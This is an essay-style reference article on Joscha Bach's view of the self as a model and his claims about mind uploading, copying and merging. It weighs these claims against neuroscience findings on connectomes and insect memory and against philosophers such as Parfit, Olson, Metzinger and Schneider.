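# Joscha Bach on mind uploading, personal identity and the continuity of the self

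## What does Joscha Bach mean when he calls the self a model?

Joscha Bach is a German cognitive scientist and AI researcher who thinks of the mind as software and of the self as something that software produces. In *EP 334 Worldviews*, the podcaster Jim Rutt says that Bach founded the California Institute for Machine Consciousness, after posts at the MIT Media Lab, Harvard and Intel Labs, and created MicroPsi, a cognitive architecture for studying how emotion and motivation relate to thought. Bach has explained his view of the self mostly in long interviews, so readers have to piece it together from remarks he made between 2021 and 2026. The view has drawn attention largely because he concludes from it that uploading or copying a mind would destroy nothing deep.

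The view bears on the old philosophical problem of personal identity, or what makes a person at one time the same person as someone at another time. Being the same person is different from being similar. Identical twins may be very alike and are still two people, while a woman of eighty may have little in common with the girl in her school photograph and is still, on the ordinary view, that girl. Most explanations of why the woman and the girl are one person appeal either to the body or to psychology. On the bodily criterion, they share one living body, or at least one brain, with an unbroken history. On the psychological criterion, which goes back to John Locke, a chain of overlapping memories, intentions and character traits connects them. Bach's account includes both bodies and memories, but he doesn't think either makes someone the same person over time.

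### A world built from nerve signals

In *The Cognitive Scientist Who Says You Don't Exist*, a 2026 conversation on Into the Impossible, the physicist Brian Keating held up a microphone and asked Bach what would happen, in the brain and in reality, if he dropped it. Bach began with the ear. Neurons comfortably fire only about 20 times a second, far too slowly to follow most sound waves, so the cochlea first splits the sound into frequency bands and passes on how much energy each one holds. The brain receives a stream of blips, and the nerves that carry them have no labels showing where they come from.

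The brain has only the statistics of its nerve signals to work with. Two nerves that always give the same signal probably end at the same point on the skin, and two that almost always do probably end at neighbouring points. With enough of these correlations, the brain can map the body's surface, and the same method works for the retina. A further layer detects patterns across the map, such as a blob moving over it. Deeper layers relate those patterns to one another, until the models from eyes, ears and skin merge into a single three-dimensional scene with colours and sounds.

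This scene is the world model, and Bach compares it to a game engine, the part of a video game that makes its objects move and collide by consistent rules. The model is useful because it predicts what will happen. Someone who decides to drop a microphone already expects the thud, and hearing it confirms the model. The model also simplifies physics. Bach told Rutt that when someone pushes one end of a plate, the whole plate seems to move at once, although in physics a wave of tiny disturbances has to travel through it first. Bach denies that anyone experiences the physical universe directly, though he doesn't deny that it exists and produces the signals.

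In the 2021 Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Joscha Bach*, Bach used control theory to explain why such a system also needs a model of itself. A thermostat compares the temperature with a set point and acts to close the gap. It needs no model because it regulates only the next moment. A controller that has to do well over a longer period must predict. Someone who wants a comfortable life may have to put up with discomfort first, and can't plan for that without some idea of what will happen when. If the task is hard enough and the controller has enough capacity, it ends up modelling its whole environment, including the thing it controls. It discovers that it has a body and a point of view by finding that changes in its own model are followed by changes in the world.

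In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Joscha Bach*, from August 2023, Bach says that newborns have attention but no personal self, and that their attention goes into building the game engine. The personal self is "created after the world is finished", as an agent that lives inside it. Adults remember only being that agent, so the world seems given to them. He suspects that the first chapter of Genesis describes this process, with a creative spirit that separates light from dark, makes space, plants and animals, and finally puts into this world a being that takes itself for a man or a woman. This reading shouldn't count as evidence about infants. The control argument is a stronger reason to expect a self-model, though it doesn't settle when one appears.

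### The puppet and the sandwich

In the conversation with Keating, Bach calls the self-model a puppet. The rest of the mind, which he calls the outer mind, generates the world and tracks how well the organism is meeting its needs. It steers the puppet by pulling its strings, and feelings are what the pulling is like from inside.

His example is hunger. When the organism runs low on food, the outer mind registers that it is "short of a sandwich" and must make up the shortage. In the self-model, this appears as a recognisable, unpleasant urge to eat and a change of priorities, so a person who was trying to solve physics puts it off. Eating brings the organism back into balance, the urge stops, and the person can attend to other things.

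The puppet doesn't need to understand this loop for it to work. A squirrel can run on the same loop, feeling the pull and learning what makes it go away. But Bach thinks that people who grasp what needs doing can treat the signal as information and act on it without feeling compelled, and that this is why adults have fewer emotions about events than children do. The puppet still can't set its own feelings. In *How a Spiritual Worldview Explains Consciousness*, Bach (2025) compares them to the score in a game, because a player who could write the score would cheat. In more technical terms, the abstract of his December talk at 38C3, *Self Models of Loving Grace* (2024), locates emotion in a self-model that a motivational system keeps reconfiguring.

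Bach says in several interviews that you are a simulation of what it would be like if you existed. Biologists find trillions of cells in a human body, and no single cell is hungry. Each one reacts to its surroundings and passes on signals, whether the message is pain or a scientific breakthrough. Bach argues that for these cells to act as one agent with one set of interests, they need a simulation of what being such an agent would be like, and that this simulation is the person.

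Bach's claim that the self is a model is narrower than a denial that people exist, though it sounds like one and the title of the Keating episode presents it as one. He told Rutt that to be real is to be implemented, meaning present in the physical world as a pattern that drives behaviour and keeps itself going. By this test the self is partly real, since the representation affects what the body does. It is also partly a "simulacrum", like a black box whose label doesn't match its contents. In 2021 he had called the notion of a person a fiction without qualification. The later wording is easier to defend, because a model may be accurate, and calling the self a model doesn't show that it is inaccurate. To show that, Bach has to point to something the model misrepresents, and his main candidate is the self's persistence through time.

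### Software that outlasts its material

Bach describes the mind as software, by which he means a causal pattern that controls what its material does and survives the replacement of that material. He says a program keeps working on different electrons and transistors as long as the new parts have the properties it needs. When a neuron dies, the mind can train another to take over its work. He told Keating on *Into the Impossible* that a single cell likewise remains the same cell as its molecules are replaced.

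Bach's favourite comparison is with money. Money can take the form of coins, paper or entries in a computer, and nobody can explain what happens in an economy by describing the coins. He insists that the case of organisms is "literally the same thing" rather than an analogy. He does allow that minds and computer programs come about differently. Engineers write programs for hardware so reliable that they can mostly ignore its faults. A mind has to grow on neurons that tire, misfire and die, so it must constantly correct errors and reorganise itself. If it fails to, the organism is gone, even though some of its cells live on for a while.

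This rules out the idea that being the same person means consisting of the same matter. Few defenders of the bodily criterion hold that idea, since living bodies also keep their form while their matter is replaced. Bach also thinks that the person the software produces keeps changing, so he doesn't adopt a version of the psychological criterion, on which you are the same person for as long as the same software keeps running. His account here consists of two claims, which he made within about a minute of each other in August 2023 and which are easy to confuse.

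### Continuity as a projection

Bach said on the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2023 that his conscious mind can create a person, and that this person is slightly different every day. In his view, he is not the person he was last year or ten years ago, and the continuity between them is a fiction that "only exists as a projection from my present self". The fiction is useful because treating past decisions as his own lets him learn from them and take responsibility for them. It also lets him plan for a future person whom he regards as himself.

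He told Rutt something similar in terms of physics, saying that an observer exists only where there is "a me-shaped hole in the universe", which lasts a moment and then gives way to another. Memory doesn't bridge the gap between these moments, because a memory is also a present state. On Manifold, the physicist Steve Hsu's podcast, Bach pointed out in 2024 that people can remember a dream as lasting two hours when they slept for much less. He thought it possible that the mind makes up all its memories of past conscious states afterwards.

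People change, but that does not show that they become different people. The woman of eighty differs from the girl in nearly every respect, and both traditional criteria were designed to allow for that. "I am not the same as I was ten years ago" is plainly true if it means "not alike", but contentious if it means "not the same person". Dreams show that a sense of elapsed time can be mistaken, but not that all remembered continuity is. The argument depends mainly on the idea that the successive versions of a person are joined only by causal links and by a present model that represents those versions as one. Someone who holds the psychological criterion could accept all of that and reply that being the same person consists in such links.

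Bach's own test of reality gives the reply some support. If the self is real to the degree that its representation is implemented and drives behaviour, then continuity should be partly real too, since a person who keeps promises and learns from mistakes has implemented quite a lot of it. "Fiction" would then be too strong a word, and "construct" would fit better. Like money, continuity would be something people maintain because it is useful, and they could in principle draw its boundaries differently.

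### Consciousness as a law

Bach also separates consciousness from the self. He uses "consciousness" to mean noticing that one is perceiving. He said on Manifold that consciousness usually comes with a self, but that in some dreams and meditative states things happen without an "I" to whom they happen.

Bach gave an early version of this idea in the 2021 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast. Fridman had asked about a tweet in which Bach consoled himself with the thought that he was not a person but a piece of software running on the brain of an ape for a few decades. Bach replied that without the memories and expectations that make people unhappy, only the state of being conscious remains, and that this is a software state. He added that "software doesn't have an identity, it's a physical law", and that this law acts in everybody.

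This is odd as it stands, because conservation of energy holds everywhere, while a program runs only where something has set it up. Bach gave a more careful version on the Lex Fridman Podcast in August 2023. He said that consciousness in particular "doesn't have an identity, it's a law", and he stated the law as a conditional: if matter is arranged so that it processes information in a certain way, consciousness will follow. He added that one person's consciousness is functionally no different from another's, though their stories, desires and connections to the world differ.

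Combustion is a fair comparison, though it isn't Bach's. All fires burn by the same chemistry, but two candle flames are still two flames. Similarly, a shared law doesn't imply that two conscious beings are one thing, or that there is no fact about which is which. Bach's wording supports the conclusion that consciousness is the same in kind everywhere. Whether he can justify a stronger claim matters a good deal when a mind is copied.

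Bach's later statements still treat consciousness as the same in everyone but describe it differently. In 2025 he said that consciousness is almost binary, either on or off, while awareness comes in degrees, and he suggested that consciousness might be part of a biological learning algorithm. He told Rutt that the ability to experience one's own experiencing doesn't vary between people ("it's the same phenomenon") and that only its contents do. He then likened it, for the sake of argument, to the consensus algorithm of a blockchain, which lets many computers, each with its own copy of a ledger, agree on a single version. In his analogy, regions of the brain each model a part of reality and likewise have to make their parts fit together. In his 2026 conversation with Keating on *Into the Impossible*, he again described people as patterns in the messages that cells exchange.

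An algorithm has no more of an identity than a law does, so the claim still holds after the change of vocabulary. But evidence could now count against it more easily. If different brains or species turned out to reach coherence by quite different procedures, consciousness might not be a single kind of thing. Bach told Rutt that the sameness of consciousness is a conjecture.

What Bach says about uploading relies on two independent claims, that continuity is a construct and that consciousness works alike in everyone. Someone could accept the first and still think that every stream of experience is a separate individual, however alike the streams may be. It is also possible to accept the second while holding that each person lasts as long as their body does.

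### Choosing an identity and seeing through it

Bach also describes what it is like to come to believe all this. He discussed seven stages of lucidity, a scheme adapted from the psychologist Robert Kegan, on the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2023. He doubts that people really develop this way, since his own children didn't go through the stages in order, and uses the scheme more as a framework for talking about minds. Two of the stages concern the self.

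At stage five, people discover how their identity is constructed. They see that their values serve a world they would like to live in, and that the identity they present to others is a kind of costume that everyone has to wear but can choose. They also see that people who vote for another party often do so through accidents of birth and experience, and that with a few small differences they might have been those people. "Identity" has a different meaning here than in the philosophical problem of personal identity. A shopkeeper who drops the shopkeeper's manner at closing time has changed roles but is still the same person. Stage five supports the idea that people can revise what they identify with, but it leaves open whether they can also decide who counts as the same person as themselves.

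In stage six, the division between the personal self and the process that generates the world collapses, and you notice that "you are a vessel that can create a person". The person is still there, but you now observe it from outside, as a representation. Bach associates this stage mostly with advanced Buddhist meditators. Some who reach such a state feel that they are one with the universe. He thinks they are misreading the experience, because the mind has stopped identifying with its self-model but everything they experience is still a pattern in their brain.

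When the neuroscientist Christof Koch came to believe, after a revelation, that consciousness is a kind of field, Bach told Rutt that such states are unreliable, because he had once dreamt of a square circle and been convinced by it. The same caution applies to Bach's own use of the experience of not being a person. A mind produces that experience too, so it can't prove that persons are only representations. The reports support a more modest conclusion. If experience sometimes continues without any sense of being someone, then consciousness can occur without the self-model, and a theory that treats the two as one thing has to explain how that happens.

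## What does he think would happen if a mind were uploaded, copied or merged?

Mind uploading means moving or reproducing a mind on something other than its original brain. It raises the engineering question of whether anyone could make a working upload of a particular person, and the separate question of whether the upload would be that person. Bach thinks the usual plan, scanning a brain's wiring and running it on a computer, would probably fail. But he sees no deep self that a successful upload could leave behind, since he regards a person's continuity from day to day as a projection from the present.

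### Neurons as a telegraph network

On Into the Impossible in 2026, Keating asked Bach whether a squirrel would be in there if a flawless copy of its connectome ran on a computer. A connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which, and Keating's version included the strength of every connection. Bach suspected that the simulation wouldn't behave anything like the animal. He called this view heretical and put his own knowledge of neuroscience at an undergraduate's level.

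His reasoning starts with cells in general. Every cell can send messages to other cells conditionally, and a large collection of such cells can in principle carry out any computation, so a body doesn't need neurons to process information. Neurons let it send signals quickly over long distances. Ordinary cells reach their neighbours with chemicals, vibrations or weak electromagnetic fields, which fade as they travel. Neurons encode their messages as spikes, much as a telegraph operator uses Morse code, and the spikes arrive intact. The code is awkward and the network uses a lot of energy, but an animal that can supply that energy can move its muscles quickly. It then has to perceive and decide quickly too, so the telegraph network grows into a second information-processing system on top of the slow one.

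Bach compares neuroscientists to aliens who discover Earth's telegraph lines from far away, notice that the traffic tracks human activity, and promise to simulate civilisation by simulating the wires. He grants that the neural telegraph network is what is talking when he talks, but doubts that it would work without the cells around it, which he thinks do much of the processing. To upload a human, he says, engineers would probably have to digitise a lot of what is inside the neurons, and many other cells as well. This would be a far bigger scan, but he sees the barrier as one of engineering and says explicitly that he isn't asking for new physics. Nothing in the argument implies that a mind can't run on a computer.

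### What the caterpillar remembered

As evidence, Bach points to experiments in which butterflies remember something they learned as caterpillars. During metamorphosis, he says, the nervous system liquefies and the connectome dissolves. If so, the connections between neurons can't have held the memory, and he mentions RNA inside cells as a possible store.

The experiment closest to his description used a moth, the tobacco hornworm. In *Retention of Memory through Metamorphosis*, Blackiston, Casey and Weiss (2008) trained caterpillars in their fifth and last larval stage eight times in one day. Each time, they exposed the caterpillars to the smell of ethyl acetate for ten seconds, then to the smell and a mild electric shock together for another ten. Each caterpillar then chose between scented and plain air in a Y-shaped tube. Of 41 trained caterpillars, 78% chose the plain air, while untrained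 ones had no preference. Four to five weeks after the training, 77% of the 27 moths tested still chose plain air. Caterpillars that had received only the smell or only the shock showed no aversion at either stage. Washing the pupae didn't remove the effect, and putting the smell on untrained pupae didn't create it, so leftover odour can't explain the aversion.

The experiment also gives a clue to how the memory survived. Caterpillars trained earlier, at the third stage, still avoided the smell two moults later, but not after they became moths. (There were only 15 of these moths, so the loss is less certain than the retention.) In fruit flies, some neurons in the mushroom bodies, a pair of brain structures that handle learning about smells, form late in larval life and keep their connections through metamorphosis, while neurons that form earlier lose theirs. Blackiston and colleagues suggest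 that the hornworm may work the same way, with late training stored in late-forming neurons. They describe their results as consistent with surviving synapses, but not proof of them. They also say the results challenge the popular belief that a caterpillar breaks down entirely, which Bach's version depends on. *Self-Improvising Memory*, a 2024 perspective article, more cautiously says that caterpillars "largely" disassemble and remodel their brains, and that some memories remain.

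A newer study weakens the example further. Poppinga, Mika and colleagues (2026), in *No evidence for aversive associative olfactory memory through metamorphosis in Drosophila*, trained fruit fly larvae in five spaced sessions to avoid a smell, using electric shock in some experiments and strong salt in others. The larvae remembered five hours later, but the adult flies didn't. Blocking most of the pruning in the main class of larval mushroom-body neurons didn't change this result. An earlier study reported the opposite in the same species, and Poppinga and colleagues leave open that other insects, or other kinds of learning, may differ.

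These neurons survive into the adult fly. If molecules inside them were enough to hold the memory, we might have expected the adults to keep it. This isn't decisive, because a memory could persist without a working circuit to retrieve it. Still, the insect evidence fits storage in connections at least as well as it fits Bach's alternative.

### What simulated worms and flies can do

Bach's other evidence is the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons (he says 309). Scientists have had a map of its wiring since 1986. To Bach's knowledge, simulations of the worm "don't produce worm like behavior", though he allowed that this might have changed in the few months before he spoke.

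Simulations had already produced some worm behaviour. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenWorm, a community project whose simulated worm can move in a basic way, and BAAIWorm, a 2024 model that connects 136 detailed neurons to a simulated body with 96 muscles. BAAIWorm's simulated worm senses its surroundings and zigzags towards a target. *The embodied brain* (2026), a review of such models, says this kind of movement is consistent with experimental observations of real worms. But real worms also learn, sleep and search for food, and *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) describes BAAIWorm as a model of one behavioural regime, well short of a complete digital twin.

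Wiring alone didn't produce the zigzag either. BAAIWorm's developers used an optimisation procedure to find synapse properties that would reproduce recorded brain activity. Researchers have measured the electrical properties of only some of the worm's neurons. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, no simulation includes neuropeptides, signalling molecules of which the worm's genome encodes more than 300. They also cite an experiment in which Randi and colleagues activated neurons with light and measured how signals spread between 23,433 pairs. The signals often didn't follow the routes expected from the wiring, because neurons also communicate outside their synapses.

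This evidence supports Bach's conclusion better than his reason for it. A bare connectome leaves out too much to reproduce a whole animal, but much of what researchers know to be missing belongs to the neurons themselves, such as the strength and timing of their synapses and the peptides they release. It is unclear how much other cells contribute, even glia, the non-neuronal cells of the nervous system. Haspel and colleagues proposed in 2023 to measure how every neuron in the worm responds to its inputs, which would take thousands of hours of experiments. If a model built on such measurements reproduced everything a worm does while treating the rest of the body as passive machinery, Bach's telegraph picture would look wrong, at least for worms.

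Fruit flies are a harder case for him. In March 2026, the San Francisco company Eon Systems announced that it had "uploaded" a fly brain, and released a video of a virtual fly that finds food, stops to groom itself and eats. The company's *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains that the brain model has about 140,000 simplified neurons, connected according to a real fly's connectome. Simulated sugar activates the neurons for feeding, and simulated dust activates those for grooming. Mineault's *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) explains that every neuron in the brain model has the same settings, and that a single constant, found by trial and error, scales all the connections. This crude model still gets feeding and grooming roughly right, which counts against Bach's prediction that nothing resembling the organism's behaviour would come out.

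The rest of the video is less impressive than it looks. Eon's fly walks using controllers that learned by imitating real flies. A few brain neurons direct these controllers through a mapping that the team partly chose by hand. Learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger are largely missing, and Eon says the result doesn't prove that structure alone is enough. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reported that, two weeks after the announcement, a preprint described a network based on a worm's connectome that could control a digital fly's body. So a body that moves like a fly is poor evidence that a fly's brain is controlling it. When a newer fly connectome set off a craze for virtual flies that played video games, Mineault wrote that "we have not uploaded flies", and noted that the fly in one popular demonstration had been overtrained on a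 single music track and made little use of what it saw.

### Moving over and taking one's aesthetics along

Bach had given a different reason for setting scanning aside well before the squirrel question. On the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2023, he argued that if continuity is a projection and consciousness works the same way everywhere, uploading doesn't require taking a brain apart synapse by synapse. A mind could instead extend itself into a larger substrate and merge with what it finds there.

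He described the process in another 2023 interview, The Inside View's *Joscha Bach on how to stop worrying and love AI*. He said that people are already uploaded onto a monkey brain, a poor substrate that the mind colonised from the inside. The host objected that growing up in a body is quite different from copying Joscha Bach into a computer. "Maybe you don't have to copy," Bach replied. "Maybe you just move over." He models this on empathy, in which two people respond to each other in a continuous loop and have experiences that neither could have alone. He thinks that with much more bandwidth than even skilled meditators achieve, a mind could come to run partly, and eventually mostly, on a new substrate.

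This is only a sketch of an engineering proposal, and his telegraph argument makes it harder to carry out. If cells around the neurons do much of the mind's work, a link that carries only spikes will miss that work, just as a connectome would. A gradual process does have one advantage over a scan, because the old body can keep doing its part while the new substrate learns.

Bach would carry a person's aesthetics over to the new system, by which he means the structure of how they look at the world and what they value in it. He thinks a system could measure this "by observation or by interaction". He doesn't think people should try to take their knowledge with them, because the new system already has all of it. Even personal secrets add little, since a psychiatrist already knows all the kinds of secrets people have, just not which ones belong to a particular person.

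That is a much lower standard than reproducing a brain, and perhaps too low. Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish a simulation, which matches what a system does, from an emulation, which also reproduces the internal causes of that behavior. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. It could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory the diary never mentions, it would most likely invent one. A copy of someone's aesthetics made by watching them would have the same weakness.

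It isn't clear that aesthetics can easily be separated from memory, though Bach could reply that he never promised to save the childhood memory. Suppose a man loves a certain kind of song because of the summer when he first heard it. A system that had learned the preference without the memory of that summer might choose songs for him well enough, but fail to understand why one of them makes him cry. The empathy scenario partly avoids this problem, because sharing a state with the man would give the system access to far more than his behaviour. But observation from outside wouldn't then be enough, and Bach would have to rely on the more demanding of his two methods.

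### The red button

Fridman asked Bach whether he would press a big red button that would upload him in this way if it meant losing the sense of identity he had lived with for so long. Bach said he would, but that his children want him to be physically present in their lives, he has a wife and friends, and he isn't finished with that way of being with them. He called these responsibilities "negotiable to some degree". Fridman asked whether the love of other people wasn't everything. Bach said it wasn't, and that one could identify with many other things, even a planetary agent emerging from all life on Earth.

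He hesitates because particular people want a particular father, husband and friend. He doesn't mention any fear that the resulting person would be someone else. This fits his theory, since someone can owe things to his children whether or not his self is a construct. But the exception also suggests that a person's continuity is more than a private convenience. His children rely on it too, and it would still matter to them even if he changed his mind about what a self is.

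### Two people wake up at noon

Moving a mind to a new substrate leaves one person, while copying it can leave two. In the part of The Inside View interview about uploads and death, Bach says the practical use of a continuous identity is credit assignment, which means working out which past decisions led to which results. He adds that a new person comes into being each morning on waking from deep sleep, and concludes that you could also wake up in some other substrate.

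He doesn't discuss there what would happen if two people woke up. Suppose a clinic scanned a sleeping woman in as much detail as Bach could ask for, including all the cells that he thinks a connectome leaves out. One woman would then wake in the clinic and another in a computer, with a simulated body. Both would remember agreeing to the scan, and each would believe that she was the one who lay down. Which of them would be the original?

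The answer has to be inferred from what Bach says about ordinary sleep. The woman in the clinic has the original body, so by the bodily criterion she is the woman who ate breakfast. On Bach's account, that criterion only identifies which body is the original. Both women construct their link to the morning from memories they have now, and both constructions are equally good. The woman in the clinic is also a new person, as she would have been after a nap without a scan. Neither woman therefore has a better claim to be the one who ate breakfast, and in the strict sense neither of them is.

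It doesn't follow that the two are one person. They see different rooms from the moment they wake, and if someone pricks the finger of one, the other feels nothing.

Copying complicates credit assignment. Both women can still learn from the mistakes of the woman they remember being. But suppose she promised at ten o'clock to repay a loan. Both remember promising, and the lender is owed the money only once. If identity is a useful construct, no hidden fact determines who must repay it, and people would have to agree on an answer, ideally before the scan.

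The case also blurs the line between copying and moving over. Suppose a mind has spread into a larger substrate until most of it runs there, and someone then cuts the connection while the old brain can still work by itself. The result is two people, as with copying. Moving over produces a single successor only if the old brain stops or stays connected. Since Bach thinks identity is a fiction either way, he can't prefer moving because it keeps the same person going. He would need a practical reason, for instance that moving might be feasible where scanning isn't, or that it gives a mind access to a richer substrate. Whether a copy preserves everything worth caring about is a separate question.

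### Whose idea of "better"?

Bach also gave a rule for merging on the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2023. When two agents meet on a shared substrate, they should merge so that the result is "at least as good as the better one of the two". He was talking about AIs, which he expects to end up as a single agent. But a few minutes later he described human uploading as merging with whatever is on the other side, which raises the question of how the rule would work for people.

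Two hypothetical agents have two goals, making discoveries and protecting other creatures. A scores 8 on discovery and 3 on protection, while B scores 5 and 7. Which agent is better depends on how much each goal counts.

| Agent | Discovery | Protection | Total if discovery counts 0.7 and protection 0.3 | Total if discovery counts 0.3 and protection 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 3 | 6.5 | 4.5 |
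| B | 5 | 7 | 5.6 | 6.4 |
| Merged, with a compromise | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Merged, with the best of both | 8 | 7 | 7.7 | 7.3 |

If the merged agent keeps the higher score on each goal, it passes Bach's test whatever the weights. Some skills may well combine like that. But when the goals compete for the same time and resources, the merged agent has to compromise. An agent that scores 6 on both goals fails under either set of weights. If A cares mostly about discovery and B mostly about protection, both will conclude that the merger made things worse.

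A and B therefore need a shared measure of "better" before they can apply the rule and merge, but they disagree about that measure. In Bach's terms, the weights are part of an agent's aesthetics. If someone uploads to carry over their aesthetics, nobody can apply the rule to their merger until they have decided whose aesthetics count.

The rule also may not protect the weaker party in a very unequal merger. Suppose a human who scores 2 and 1 joins a system that scores 90 and 95. A merged agent that scores 90 and 95 satisfies the rule even if the system has absorbed nothing from the human. The human's way of seeing things is safe only if the system's own measure of "better" already gives it some weight.

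## Does it follow that nothing is lost when a person is replaced by a copy?

Bach's reasons for being relaxed about uploads and copies are scattered across conversations. The numbered argument here is a reconstruction, mostly from a few minutes of his August 2023 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast.

1. A person is a representation that a mind makes in the present.
2. The person's sameness over time is a projection from that representation.
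3. Consciousness works the same way wherever it occurs, and it has no owner.
4. So someone who knew all about an upload's body, mind and causal history would have no further fact to discover about whether the original person had survived in it.
5. So nothing is lost when a good enough upload replaces a person.

Bach says almost exactly this about the self, its continuity and consciousness, but the two conclusions are inferences from how he talks about uploading. The quotation site Quotewise attributes to him an undated remark that comes close to them, that to upload yourself you make "a machine that thinks it's you", which is what you already are. He was more careful on Into the Impossible in 2026, saying that two minds should merge so that "nothing important gets lost", which leaves open what is important.

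Even if the earlier steps are true, they don't establish that nothing is lost. An upload could lose the memory of a particular summer, or a body that a child is used to hugging, even if there is no further fact of survival for it to preserve. The conclusion follows only if the upload also carries over everything else worth keeping.

### What Parfit would keep

The British philosopher Derek Parfit defended something close to Bach's view in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), and the term "further fact" is his. Weir (2024), in *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism*, explains the idea by comparing people to nations. Whether England was the same nation after 1066 depends on how much continuity of population, territory and culture you require. A historian who knew all about those continuities would have nothing left to find out about whether it was the same nation. Parfit thought the same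 was true of people, but most of us assume it isn't. If surgeons were about to replace half your brain with silicon, you would want to know whether the person who woke up would be you, and you would expect the answer to be yes or no.

Parfit also argues that identity isn't what matters in survival. Weir restates the argument with uploads. Suppose that copying your mind onto one computer would be as good as surviving. Now suppose that technicians copy it onto two. The uploads are different people, so they can't both be you, and neither has a better claim to be you than the other, so neither is. Yet the first upload has gone just as well as it would have alone. It would be absurd to say that you died because a second upload also succeeded, so identity can't be what made the single upload as good as surviving.

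Parfit gives psychological connectedness and continuity the importance usually given to identity. Connectedness consists of direct links, such as remembering an experience or carrying out an earlier intention, and continuity consists of overlapping chains of them. *Reasons and Persons* sets a rough threshold, on which two days of a life are strongly connected if they share at least half as many direct links as consecutive days do in almost everyone's life. *Never forget where you came from*, a Stanford summary of the argument, adds the condition that if anything justifies our special concern for our future selves, these links do.

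Bach would keep less than Parfit, since he would carry over a person's aesthetics and leave their memories and knowledge behind. Parfit's links require causation as well as similarity, so a system that already knew about every kind of summer wouldn't thereby remember yours, because your summer didn't cause its knowledge. An upload of the kind Bach describes would preserve some links, since character counts, but it would probably fall well short of the threshold. Parfit's argument therefore supports Bach's denial that there is a deep fact about survival, but not his view that memories and knowledge can be left behind.

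### The animal that gets up in the morning

A mind could rebuild its self-model every day while the thing it models persists, just as a harbour master might draw a new chart of the same coastline every morning.

The obvious candidate for what is lost is the living organism. Animalists, such as the philosopher Eric Olson, think that we are living organisms. In *Transfer of Personality to a Synthetic Human*, Bamford and Danaher (2017) summarise this as the view that we last only as long as the biological systems that keep the body in balance. If animalists are right, the same animal goes to bed and gets up, however its brain represents the fact, but the upload is someone else. Olson's view is a general theory of what people are and is not specific to Bach.

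Bach could reply that an organism is no more a real, lasting thing than a self is. He told Keating on Into the Impossible that an organism "is not a natural kind", only a colony of cells. This reply is weaker than it seems, because he also counts a cell as the same cell for as long as its program keeps running. By that standard, a body that runs one program from birth to age eighty is one organism throughout, and a self-model that represents it as lasting is accurate.

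Bach would do better to accept that the organism persists and deny that this is what people care about. A standard objection to animalism is that if surgeons moved your brain into a new body and kept the old one breathing, you probably wouldn't think you had stayed behind. Bach would then be claiming that something does last from day to day but that losing it isn't what makes death frightening, which is a weaker claim and easier to defend.

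*Nondestructive Mind Uploading and the Stream of Consciousness* (Wiley, 2023) describes patients with severe hypothermia whom doctors revived after their bodies had cooled to below 14°C. Neurons stop working below about 21°C, so Wiley concludes that one woman's brain was completely inactive for an hour. Nobody thinks that a different person woke up. If Wiley is right, her mind came back after it had stopped, so a pause can't be what makes an upload someone else. But the structure that restarted her mind had stayed in one body, so an animalist can explain the case equally well.

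Like Bach, the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger thinks that the self is a model, but he doubts that it could be uploaded. In Nautilus' *You Can't Upload Your "Self" Into Virtual Reality* (2016), he argues that much of the human self-model depends on gut feelings, signals from the inner organs and the sense of balance. A self-model copied out of the body would lose all that, including the feeling of having weight. He thinks the technical problems are probably insurmountable. He was criticising Silicon Valley's hopes of immortality, and his argument only partly applies to Bach, who agrees that a scan would have to include far more than the wiring between neurons. Engineers could also try to simulate the signals from the gut. Metzinger himself asks why artificial selves should merely replicate what biology has made.

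They differ more over how much the original body matters. Bach told Fridman that someone who had moved to a larger substrate might create a new body that they liked more. But in his own theory, the rest of the mind steers the self-model through feelings, many of which track the needs of a particular body. With a different body, the mind would steer it differently, and the resulting person might soon have rather different aesthetics.

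### One kind of consciousness, many conscious beings

Even if consciousness follows the same law everywhere, it can occur in separate instances, as candle flames do, and one instance can suffer or end while the others do not.

In one of Parfit's cases, a scanner builds a copy of him on Mars but leaves him on Earth with a damaged heart and a few days to live. Parfit thinks that he has as much reason to care about the copy as about himself, and that his situation is about as good as ordinary survival. But the copy's good health does not relieve the chest pains of the man on Earth, and when his heart stops, a stream of experience ends that would otherwise have continued.

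Bach could accept that there are separate instances but deny that any of them lasts. If an observer exists only for a moment, as he told Rutt, then death ends a series of observers rather than a single lasting one. But a momentary observer can still feel pain, so it matters which instances suffer and how many there are.

The timing of a replacement matters too. Suppose a copy takes a woman's place while she is asleep. One person gets up in the morning, as would have happened anyway. Suppose instead that the original also wakes up, and is killed an hour later because the copy can carry on in her place. The world then has one life fewer than if she had lived. Bach could call this no loss only if a second life much like the first were worth nothing, and his premises don't imply that.

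Susan Schneider, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, thinks that even the first version kills someone. Responding to the futurist Ray Kurzweil, she told Nautilus that uploading would be "suicide". One of her two worries is that silicon may not be capable of consciousness. Bach assumes that the right arrangement of information processing is enough for consciousness, but if he is wrong, everything is lost in the replacement, whatever the truth about identity. Schneider suggests testing this by replacing the parts of the brain responsible for consciousness with chips and seeing whether experience continues.

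Schneider also worries that a conscious upload might be only a copy, while you are dead. Wang (2026) makes the same point against uploading in general, arguing that the upload's consciousness would belong to "it" and no longer to "me". This assumes that there is a deep fact about which consciousness is mine. Bach denies that, so Schneider and Wang would need to show it. But the two streams are separate whether or not there is such a fact.

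Keith Wiley, who sits on the board of the uploading organisation Carboncopies, rejects the word "copy". He argues that people who say "you would stay in your old body" have already decided which of the two is you. The upload's memories lead back to the time before the scan as smoothly as the original's do. In Wiley's theory of branching identity, both continue the earlier person because both were her. He treats a person as a type, much as a song is a type with many performances. The original and the upload become different types once their experiences diverge.

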